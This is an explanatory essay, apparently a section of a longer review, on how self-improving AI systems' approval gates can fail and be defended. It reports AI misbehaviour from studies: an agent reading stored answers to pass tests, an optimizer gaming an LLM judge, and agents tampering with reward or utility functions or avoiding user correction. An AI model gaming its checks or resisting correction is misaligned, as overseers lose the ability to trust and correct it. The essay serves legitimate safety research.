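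Later releases let the system improve its problem-solving strategy as well as its policy, but it still could not change the acceptance criteria. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that only made the model more confident. Soni reports that the core rules for actions stayed the same through six further releases. This is some evidence that part of a gate can stay fixed while the system around it grows, although the same developer chose both the rules and the releases.

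### When a stricter rule does harm

Soni argues that an unattended system with this asymmetry "can only converge toward caution." But a stricter rule isn't necessarily safer, particularly in a design like Soni's, where human actions also go through the ring. The following cases are hypothetical.

Suppose a faulty package breaks a build, and the system responds by adding package updates to its blocked categories. On Saturday a vendor announces a serious security flaw in another package and releases a fix. The fix is a package update, so the gate blocks it, and the stricter rule leaves the company exposed to the flaw until a person unblocks the category.

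Suppose an agent kills a database process by mistake, and the system responds with a rule that blocks all commands that terminate production processes. That rule may also block the operator's command to shut down the agent. Soni's check covers what happens after a kill command goes through, but not whether a new rule could block it.

The worst case is a rule change that the operator can't undo. Suppose the ring gives policy edits a score of 0.65, perhaps because they are rare and so look novel. With the cutoff at 0.80, the operator's edit goes through. With the cutoff at 0.59, it gets a "notify" verdict, which does little harm if it only sends someone a message. But Soni also writes that the ring issues a token only on an "allow" verdict. Taken literally, this means the operator can no longer restore the old cutoff, and the gate has become fixed without anyone deciding that it should be.

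Soni's pipeline gives some protection against rules that are too strict. In an earlier experiment, the system tuned its own thresholds, and the share of risky cases it missed fell from 0.50, 0.58 and 0.67 to zero on three held-out collections, with no false alarms. The pipeline reuses this before-and-after comparison, so it should catch a tightening that blocks legitimate actions in the recorded cases. But emergency patches and shutdowns are rare, so the records may not contain any.

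Automatic tightening can also go too far in small steps. Each new restriction may look reasonable given the evidence for it, but after fifty of them the agent may be unable to do its job. Someone who can feed the system misleading evidence could cause this deliberately. Soni's red team found that adversarial evidence couldn't produce a proposal outside the permitted language, but that language allows excessive restrictions.

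### Defining the direction

These problems arise because "stricter" usually means only that the rules permit less. A better definition would say whose authority shrinks and which actions have to stay possible. Let A_G(c) be the set of effects that the rules G let a person or component c bring about, and let K be a list of recovery actions, such as stopping the system, revoking a credential, restoring an earlier version, installing an emergency patch and correcting the gate's rules. A change from G to G′ would count as tightening only if, in every state,

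A_G′(learner) ⊆ A_G(learner)

A_G(others) ∩ K ⊆ A_G′(others)

The first condition is that the learner, including any sub-agents it creates, gains no new effects. The second is that the "others", meaning the operator and the components that carry out recovery, keep every recovery action they had. The blocked patch, the blocked shutdown and the blocked policy edit all fail the second condition, so they would need a person's approval even though they only remove permissions.

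The first condition compares effects because comparing only the numbers in the rules can be misleading. Suppose the ring used to score an action at 0.85, above the old cutoff of 0.80, so it didn't pass. If someone retrains the scorer and the action now gets 0.55, it passes even under the new cutoff of 0.59. The gate has become looser, even though the lower cutoff looks stricter. Soni's 291-state model leaves out the learned scorer, so checking that model couldn't reveal this.

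It is easy to check whether one gate permits less than another for thresholds and block lists, provided the scorer stays the same, but this is not always possible for arbitrary code. A second advantage of Soni's limited language is therefore that a program can compute whether a change tightens or loosens the gate.

The simplest way to satisfy the second condition is probably to exempt recovery actions from risk scoring and check the operator's credential instead. A label such as "emergency patch" would not be enough, because the agent could use it too. Anyone who stole the credential could bypass the risk scoring, so patches and rule changes should require stronger authentication than a plain stop command. Only the outside authority should be able to edit K. To limit gradual over-tightening, the operator could approve in advance that automatic restrictions lapse after a week unless someone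 confirms them, since the rules would only return to a version that a person had already accepted.

### Rewriting by proof

The fourth answer involves no outside approver. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with a program for solving problems and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that scores its future, for instance by expected total reward.

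The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a *target theorem*:

u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep running the present program)

When the machine finds a proof that switching to a replacement is worth more than continuing to search, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. The value of continuing to search includes any better replacement the machine might find later, so if the axioms are consistent, the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting.

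The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the brief time needed to install it.

The regress disappears because changes to the approver have to meet the same standard as any other change. The utility of switching to a new program depends on everything that program will do, including its later rewrites, so one proof covers those too. In Schmidhuber's words, all the meta-levels "are collapsed into one." The machine can even remove the gate. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher to save time.

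The original axioms and utility function determine which changes are allowed, so whoever wrote them has final authority. The machine may change its utility function only if the change is provably better according to the present one. Schmidhuber presents this as a safeguard against a bogus function that offers large rewards, but the rule also blocks corrections. Suppose the present function counts finished jobs, and the operator wants to add a penalty for security flaws. If the new function would lead the machine to finish fewer jobs, the change is worse according to the present function, and the machine won't find a valid proof in its favor. The operator would have to go around the gate, for example by reinstalling the software from outside. The machine also has to pass over any improvement whose value it can't prove.

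### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A gate that relies on proofs has trouble approving even a successor that uses the same proof system. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. They found that the most straightforward way to formalize this runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty related to Gödel's theorems.

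Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain the obstacle with a design that closely resembles an authorization gate. A *suggester*, which nobody fully trusts, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. A *verifier* checks the proof in a formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The system takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

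Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor with the same kind of verifier. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof in T, so the present verifier needs to know that what T proves is true. For each relevant statement φ, it needs

T ⊢ (if T proves φ, then φ)

The designers presumably believe this, or they wouldn't have chosen T. But by Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. If T proved that implication for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including "every available action is at least as good as the default", and the gate would approve anything.

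The proof constructs a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ." Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves that it proves ψ, and together these give φ. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ." Adding the trust assumption about φ gives "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ and, by the first step, φ.

Without the trust assumption, the theory may still be sound, but this argument can no longer justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine has the same problem with ordinary changes, because doing nothing leaves an identical machine running. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept any program, including the best possible one. It therefore can't prove that switching now is strictly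 better than staying the same.

Too much trust in a successor also causes trouble outside formal logic. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a good argument that waiting is fine. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. The paradox can arise without Löb's theorem. For example, a guard that runs tests could postpone retesting a suspicious tool every night because it expects the next night's guard to deal with it.

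### Ways around the obstacle

One way around this is to use a chain of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the assumption that what the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. Each approver has to be stronger than the system it approves, so after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another in this way.

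Fallenstein and Soares consider another result more promising, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory trusts the next, but only about claims that something holds at every time step, where a program can check each step. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time t," for every t, can qualify if the environment is computable. An agent using these theories could justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares adapt the method to utilities that give less weight to later rewards, but they call a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

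Researchers have also tried replacing proof with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch theorems in which an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior. Another rules out cases where a policy is better as a whole but the agent judges some of its individual actions to be worse. Demski and colleagues call this second assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and they expect such theorems to need much more work before they yield practical advice. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system still ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

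A company can avoid much of this by requiring a weaker proof before it approves a new version of the guard, namely that the new guard accepts nothing the old one would have refused. This is a claim about two particular programs, so it doesn't require any theory to prove its own soundness. Trust in the new guard then rests on trust in the old one, which a person has already approved. The method works only for changes that make the guard stricter, and it needs a separate check that the recovery actions in K still work.

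### The price of a wrong rule

The answers differ most in what happens after a mistake. The table compares a rule that is too strict, such as the one-hour limit, with one that is too loose, such as an exemption from review for test tools.

| Who may change the gate | Final authority | If the rule is too strict | If the rule is too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Whoever wrote the rules | Work stops until the company replaces the gate | The flaw stays open until the company replaces the gate |
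| An outside authority | Whoever holds the signing key | Work waits for a person | The flaw stays open until a person notices it |
| The system for tightening, a person for loosening | The person who approves loosening | Work waits for a person, and the system may add similar mistakes | The system may close the flaw itself |
| The system, by proof | The original axioms and utility function | The rule goes only if the machine proves that this raises utility | The flaw may stay for good if it raises utility |

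For the coding agent, automatic tightening is probably the best choice for thresholds and block lists, as long as the second condition protects the operator's recovery actions. The system can then close an obvious gap overnight, and a person can undo a bad restriction the next morning. The rules that define K, the language for proposals and the test of direction should change only with an outside signature, because a mistake in any of them could make it impossible to correct the others.

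## Can an automatic gate tell a good change from a bad one?

Even if the company has closed every route around its gate and settled who may change the gate's rules, the gate can approve a bad test tool. It may be unable to determine what the tool will do on jobs nobody has tried, or it may count a lucky test result as a real improvement.

### Soundness and completeness

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic gate could get every decision right. They treat the current system p and its proposed replacement q as programs, and give every program a true score J. The gate V is a program that always finishes and answers 1 to accept q or 0 to refuse it. Ideally it would have two properties:

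- **Soundness:** if V accepts q, then J(q) > J(p), so the gate never accepts a change that isn't an improvement.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V accepts q, so the gate never refuses a real improvement.

If q can be any program, no gate is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

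The proof uses a score J, which is 1 if a program given the input 0 eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate q runs the gate V to find out whether q should replace p, then outputs the opposite of the gate's answer. If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1, so the gate has refused an improvement. The program q can run the gate on itself because of Kleene's recursion theorem, which in effect lets a program use its own full text as data.

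In the coding example, q would be a test tool that leaves out the access-control tests if the guard approves it and includes them if the guard refuses it. The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and has at least two values that can be ranked, so it covers whether a tool is safe as well as whether it is better.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a result about an easier task, in which an automatic searcher only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any. The searcher may even read the code that generates the list. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other proposal is a copy of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and is no better than p. If it doesn't, the first proposal outputs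 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement.

These are worst-case results. Every gate gets some candidate wrong, but the theorems don't show how common such candidates are or whether a company would ever encounter one. A gate can be sound if it accepts only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements.

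### Random, hidden and stateful gates

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other change with probability at most 1/3. If it always finishes, however the coins land, it can use only finitely many coin sequences on each proposal. A deterministic program could run the gate on all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the proposal if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be sound and complete, which is impossible, so the random gate can't exist.

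Hiding the gate's code prevents the agent from deliberately writing the candidate that defeats it. That candidate still exists, so the gate can't be right about every program. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because an agent can learn to predict the gate from past verdicts and reviewers' comments. Fully preventing the agent from constructing such a candidate would require withholding all of the gate's feedback, which would also deprive the agent of information it needs to make better proposals.

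A gate that changes over time, for example by becoming stricter after each bad approval, is still an ordinary gate at any given moment. Some candidate therefore always defeats it, although which candidate does so may change as the gate changes.

The theorems apply only to procedures that a program could carry out and that always finish, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But the person can still be wrong. A reviewer who reads the test tool's code also has no general method for predicting what the tool will do. If she only works through a checklist that a script could follow, the theorems apply to her too.

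### What time limits restore

In practice, a company doesn't wait forever for a test to finish. Moser and colleagues therefore define a bounded score J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one. An automatic search can then run the current program and each proposal for up to T steps, and return only the first proposal with a higher bounded score. If the generator produces all its proposals in time and at least one scores higher than the current program, the search always finds one.

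The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem. It would have to run the search before it could do the opposite of what the search decides. But the search runs each candidate for up to T steps, so running the whole search takes more than T steps. The candidate reaches its time limit before it gives an answer and scores 0.

The limits can differ between proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them before testing begins. Further conditions apply to agents that interact with an environment, including a finite set of possible actions and observations and known probabilities for what happens next. A simulator may meet these conditions, but a live repository used by forty developers doesn't.

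### Five updates that raise the measured score

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, and the true score can fall while the bounded score rises. Moser and colleagues prove this for any even number of tasks. Suppose the system starts out doing ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the system fast on one task and breaks another.

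| Updates accepted | Correct within the limit (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score must accept all five updates. No program in the example refers to itself, and nobody is trying to fool the gate.

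These numbers are artificial, since most companies would be suspicious of a test that gave a working system a score of 0. In a milder case, the gate might allow ten minutes per job, so that long jobs such as database migrations already count as failures. An agent could then lose the ability to do those jobs without lowering its score, and any speedup on short jobs would raise it.

The suggested remedy is to keep a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeat the evaluation with a much longer limit. In the example, a slightly longer limit would reveal the loss after the first update. The longer evaluation should presumably compare the current system with both the original and the previous version. It is still unclear how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the evaluation schedule.

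### False approvals from repeated testing

So far the gate has measured the bounded score exactly. A real gate usually tests a sample of jobs, and a useless change can do well on the sample by luck. Suppose the guard uses a statistical test that passes a useless change only 5% of the time. If the agent proposes twenty useless changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

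1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If a gate wrongly approves 5% of bad changes, an agent that submits twenty of them will get one through on average. An agent can easily produce twenty proposals in a day, so an error rate that would be acceptable for a single decision is much too high here.

The simplest correction is an *error budget*. To keep the total chance of a false approval under 5%, the guard divides the 5% among the twenty tests, so each useless change has a 0.25% chance of passing. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. The stricter threshold also makes real improvements harder to detect. By the usual approximation, the guard needs a little more than twice as many test cases to keep an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a given size.

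If the system keeps improving itself for years, each new test also has to get a smaller share of the fixed budget, until no realistic improvement can pass.

### Gradual decline in medical software

Small errors can also add up even when each decision looks reasonable. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical software agree on a procedure for updates in advance and then release any update that passed it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such procedures for software that classifies patients, to look for *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, where a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first if each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before.

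Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. Suppose the first update lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, and the second lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

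Feng and colleagues tested the policies in different scenarios. In one, the proposed updates got steadily worse in an alternating pattern. In another, they first improved, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement.

| Policy | What a new version must be acceptable against | Final specificity, steady decline | Final specificity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
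| Blind | Nothing, since every update passes | Close to guessing | 0.712 |
| Reset | The last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| BAC | Every version approved so far, with an error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| BABR | The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 0.782 | 0.799 |

Under steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost roughly seven points of both sensitivity and specificity. Baseline prevented this but did badly in the second scenario, because once the software had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still compare well with the original. Only BAC and BABR did well in both scenarios.

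BAC stands for "bad approval count." The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within any window of 15 periods at or below 0.2. Each test uses part of this budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. This solves the problem of the budget running out, but the guarantee now covers only one window at a time, so bad approvals can still accumulate over many years.

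The policy also delays good updates. When the developer kept retraining the software on more data, BAC and Blind both ended with a specificity of about 0.95. But BAC's average over the whole run was 0.858, compared with 0.928 for Blind, because BAC required stronger evidence before approving an update.

The guarantee also depends on a stable population. In another simulation, the relative quality of different versions kept changing. BAC approved versions that looked better only temporarily, and its average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that these methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. All of these results come from simulations with 50 runs per scenario, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of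 how often it does. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

The Infinity Machine may have the same weakness as Reset, because its gate allows the score to drop by 0.03 and the cost to grow 1.5-fold. If it always compares an edit with the current version, ten accepted edits could lower the score by 0.3 and multiply the cost by 1.5^10, or about 58. Comparing each edit with the original and with the best version so far would prevent this with little extra work.

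### Reusing held-out tests

The medical policies test each update on newly collected data. If a company has only one set of held-out tests, the agent learns a little about those tests from every verdict. After enough attempts, it may find changes that do well only on those tests.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by releasing only one bit per test, "approved" or "not approved." One can then count every proposal the agent might make. There is one possible first proposal, two possible second proposals (one for each first verdict), four possible third proposals, and so on, for a total of 2^T − 1 over T tests. For 15 tests that is 32,767, and dividing a 10% error budget equally among them leaves about three in a million for each.

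Such a small share makes it very hard for a real improvement to pass, so Feng and colleagues use the budget more efficiently. When the gate approves a change, it passes that test's share on to later tests. The gate can also allow for the similarity between successive versions, since similar versions tend to succeed or fail on the same cases. In a third method, the developer states in advance how they expect to update the model, and the test gains power when the real proposals stay close to that plan.

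In one simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were harmful. The developer searched for changes that happened to suit the 100 test cases. A gate that tested each change separately at the 10% level approved at least one harmful change in 75% of runs. By the end, it reported that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The corrected methods all kept the chance of any bad approval to 10%.

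The methods differed more in how many good changes they approved. In a second simulation, with 15 tests on 800 cases, dividing the budget equally led to about 2 approvals. Passing shares on raised this to 4.5, accounting for similarity between versions raised it to 5, and using a plan stated in advance raised it to 5.5. The last method ended with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care data, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

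This approach conflicts with the earlier advice that a refusal should include a reason. If the guard reports which held-out tests the new tool failed, the agent can fix those cases individually, and the tests are no longer held out. The company could fully explain refusals made for procedural reasons, such as a missing permission, but report only a pass or fail for held-out tests. The agent would need a separate set of tests for debugging.

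### A validation margin and a cap on capacity

An error budget limits how often the gate can test. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) instead limits what the system can become. It uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of models is. This is the largest number of cases for which the family can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, a classifier that draws a polynomial curve becomes more flexible with each added term, and with enough terms it can fit any set of answers, including random ones.

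A self-modifying system provably keeps the standard guarantee of learning from a finite sample if and only if all the models it could ever reach, taken together, have a bounded VC dimension. Bounding each version separately isn't enough. A single fixed table of answers has no flexibility, but the set of all possible tables can match any answers, so an agent that rewrites its table after every test could appear to improve indefinitely without learning anything that applies to new cases.

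Their rule accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. Write R̂_V for a model's error rate on a validation set, a sample kept separate from the training data. The change must satisfy

R̂_V(new) ≤ R̂_V(old) − (2ε_V + τ)

and the new model, along with every other model its design allows, must belong to a fixed family with a VC dimension of at most K. Here τ is the real improvement that the company requires. The allowance for sampling error, ε_V, is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ_V, the measured error of every model in the family is within ε_V of its true error R. For a validation set of n cases, ε_V is proportional to

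√((K + log(1/δ_V)) / n)

The first part of their theorem is that, with this probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. Since measured and true errors differ by at most ε_V,

R(new) ≤ R̂_V(new) + ε_V ≤ R̂_V(old) − ε_V − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

The margin contains ε_V twice because the validation set may overstate the old model's error and understate the new one's. The margin also limits the number of accepted changes. If the system starts with a 30% error rate, the best model in the family has 10%, and τ is 2 points, the gate can accept at most ten. The second part of the theorem shows that, given enough training data, the final model will with high probability be nearly as good as the best one its design allows. This requires each training run to find a model that makes close to the fewest possible errors on the training data.

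The formula doesn't include the number of proposals because ε_V covers every model in the family at once, so the gate can test a thousand proposals on the same validation set without weakening the guarantee. But the company has to fix the family, the cap and the margins before looking at that set. If it later relaxes a margin because too few changes pass, it needs new data or another form of protection.

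The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose K is 100, δ_V is 5%, and there are 10,000 validation cases. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, but if it is 1, ε_V is about 0.10, and a change would have to lower the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Reducing ε_V to 0.01 would take about a million cases, and a large neural network would need many more because its K would be far above 100. Wang and colleagues note that deep learning often works much better than such worst-case bounds predict. A company may well be right to rely on this, but it would no longer have the guarantee.

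There is also no ready way to calculate K for a coding agent that can add tools, memories and new models. Wang and colleagues describe constructing a usable estimate as an open problem, particularly when several parts of the system change together. Their rule must also stay fixed, or any change to it must preserve the same cap, which brings back the regress from the previous section.

### Language models as judges

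These methods reduce mistakes caused by luck, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Many qualities, such as whether code is readable, have no simple test, so developers often ask a language model to score them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems in which one model rewrites prompts and another judges the results. Most of the ten sets of test cases concerned contracts and legal compliance, and one concerned code quality.

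In an early version of the code-quality system, a model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the program running it couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Human reviewers' scores were often close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose that rewrite.

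The judge also made its own errors. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. A single wrong score does limited harm, but an improvement loop keeps whatever changes score well, so it can build on the judge's mistakes. One judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain standard phrases, and the optimizer added those phrases to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems. In another case, a data error had marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the contract, but the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

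Better instructions for the judge didn't help much. Wahi tried six versions on 54 code directories. The first matched the reference score for 25 of them (46.3%), and four rounds of more detailed instructions lowered the match rate to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to explain itself before scoring raised it to 51.9%, or 28 directories. However, Wahi ran each version only once, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. The result is weak evidence for putting the explanation first, but together with the failed rewrites it is fairly good evidence that careful wording won't make the judge reliable.

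### Fixed checks decide and the model advises

Wahi's solution, called PROCTOR, gives fixed checks priority over the judge. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the edit. None of them can apply it. A coordinating agent first runs mechanical checks, which limit the number of changes and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the edited prompt still has the required output format. Let M(p) and T(p) be 1 if edit p passes the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review. The system applies p only if

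M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. The Teacher can therefore veto an edit, but it can't save one that fails a mechanical check.

PROCTOR also uses *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a contract test that mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. When the agent had access to files from earlier runs, it found the stored answers and passed all 47 cases, including this one. Without that access, it passed 68.1% of them. A perfect score on a set that contains a canary case is therefore a reason to investigate.

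Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counts 13 edits that the fixed checks refused or reversed. Six of these lowered the pass rate after the Teacher approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, which is good evidence that the Teacher shouldn't make the final decision. The total of 13 is less certain because it includes the empty scoring guide, which only a human audit caught, according to the detailed account. Two others of the 13 were edits with too many examples, which the optimizer's own instructions had allowed.

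The rule for keeping an edit is weak compared with the statistical methods above. It requires no margin of improvement, so an edit that does nothing has at least an even chance of passing. The best evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases comes from the largest set, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones.

The pass rate isn't independent of the judge either. In two of the contract sets, a language model decides whether each answer passes, so the fixed rule compares numbers that a model produced. The edit that added phrases the judge scores highly would have satisfied that rule, because it raised the measured score. All the models in the system also come from one family, so the judge may miss the same problems as the optimizer.

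For the test tool, the company could rely much less on a model. It could collect 300 past bugs that the full suite caught and the agent has never seen, and count how many the tool would have missed. If the tool misses none, and future bugs resemble past ones, its true miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The company should count access-control bugs separately, because 300 bugs may include only five of them. A model could then read the tool's code for problems that wouldn't show up in the count, such as a rule that works only for the current folder names. The model could block the tool but not approve it.

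## Do learning systems tamper with the machinery that judges them?

The company can use a collection of 300 past bugs to evaluate the test tool only if the agent leaves both the bugs and the counting script alone. Permissions can enforce this, but they have gaps, which matter more if learning systems tend to find and use them. Older theory describes when an agent would gain by altering its own evaluation. A 2026 audit of self-improving systems reports many edits that appear to do this, though it is hard to tell how many of its findings are correct.

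### When rewriting the goal pays

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies ideal agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the rule that scores each outcome from 0 to 1. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent gains by sending that command depends on whether it scores later outcomes with its present function or with whatever function it has by then, and on whether it recognises that a new function would change how it acts.

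Suppose an agent earns 0.7 on each job and discounts each later job by a further factor of 0.9. Honest work is then worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. If the agent rewrites the function that scores its work to return 1, it no longer has a reason to do good work. Suppose the original function would give each job after the rewrite only 0.1.

| Type of agent | Scores later jobs with | Expects to act later on | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it |
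|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it has by then | Either policy | 7 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present policy | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | Its present function | The policy it will really have | 7 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent does best by rewriting its utility function, whatever its task. They warn that agents built to maximize reward at every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, have this incentive. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent makes only changes that are no worse by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain from it, and the 2016 proof removes that condition.

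However, the realistic agent would, like the Gödel machine, reject its designers' corrections to a faulty utility function, so it is not an ideal proposer. The theorem also covers only the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to give high reward when it isn't winning. The coding agent's equivalent would be to follow the guard's rules but edit the fixtures.

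### Altering the rule or its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, by altering either the program that computes its reward or the feedback that trains that program. It can also tamper with the information the program receives. They treat tampering as an *instrumental goal* if the agent can do it and it raises the reward the agent observes.

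To check for such a goal, they draw arrows from causes to their effects. Tampering with a component can increase the agent's reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that component, to the reward. Even then, the agent may have no use for that path. The closure search described earlier finds what an agent can reach, and this analysis shows whether reaching it could increase the agent's reward.

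Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds. At each step the agent observes the reward

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular tile. The values start out wrong, so that rocks rather than diamonds earn reward, but visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would observe a reward of 3, while the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

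One remedy is Schmidhuber's rule for the Gödel machine, under which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function. The result depends on whether the agent takes into account that a new function would change its later behavior. If it does, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which makes the designer's mistake permanent. If it instead plans as though its current function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. This second agent closely resembles the "ignorant" agent of 2016, whose indifference was dangerous because it could lead to accidental damage. Here the same indifference lets the user correct the agent.

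In another design, the agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's input as evidence about it. It visits the user as soon as it can, provided it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. But it may ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how users behave.

Tampered inputs need a different remedy. In a second grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The agent needs accurate beliefs to plan well, so the fake pictures wouldn't raise its reward. The reward function would have to read those beliefs correctly, which is hard with a large neural network.

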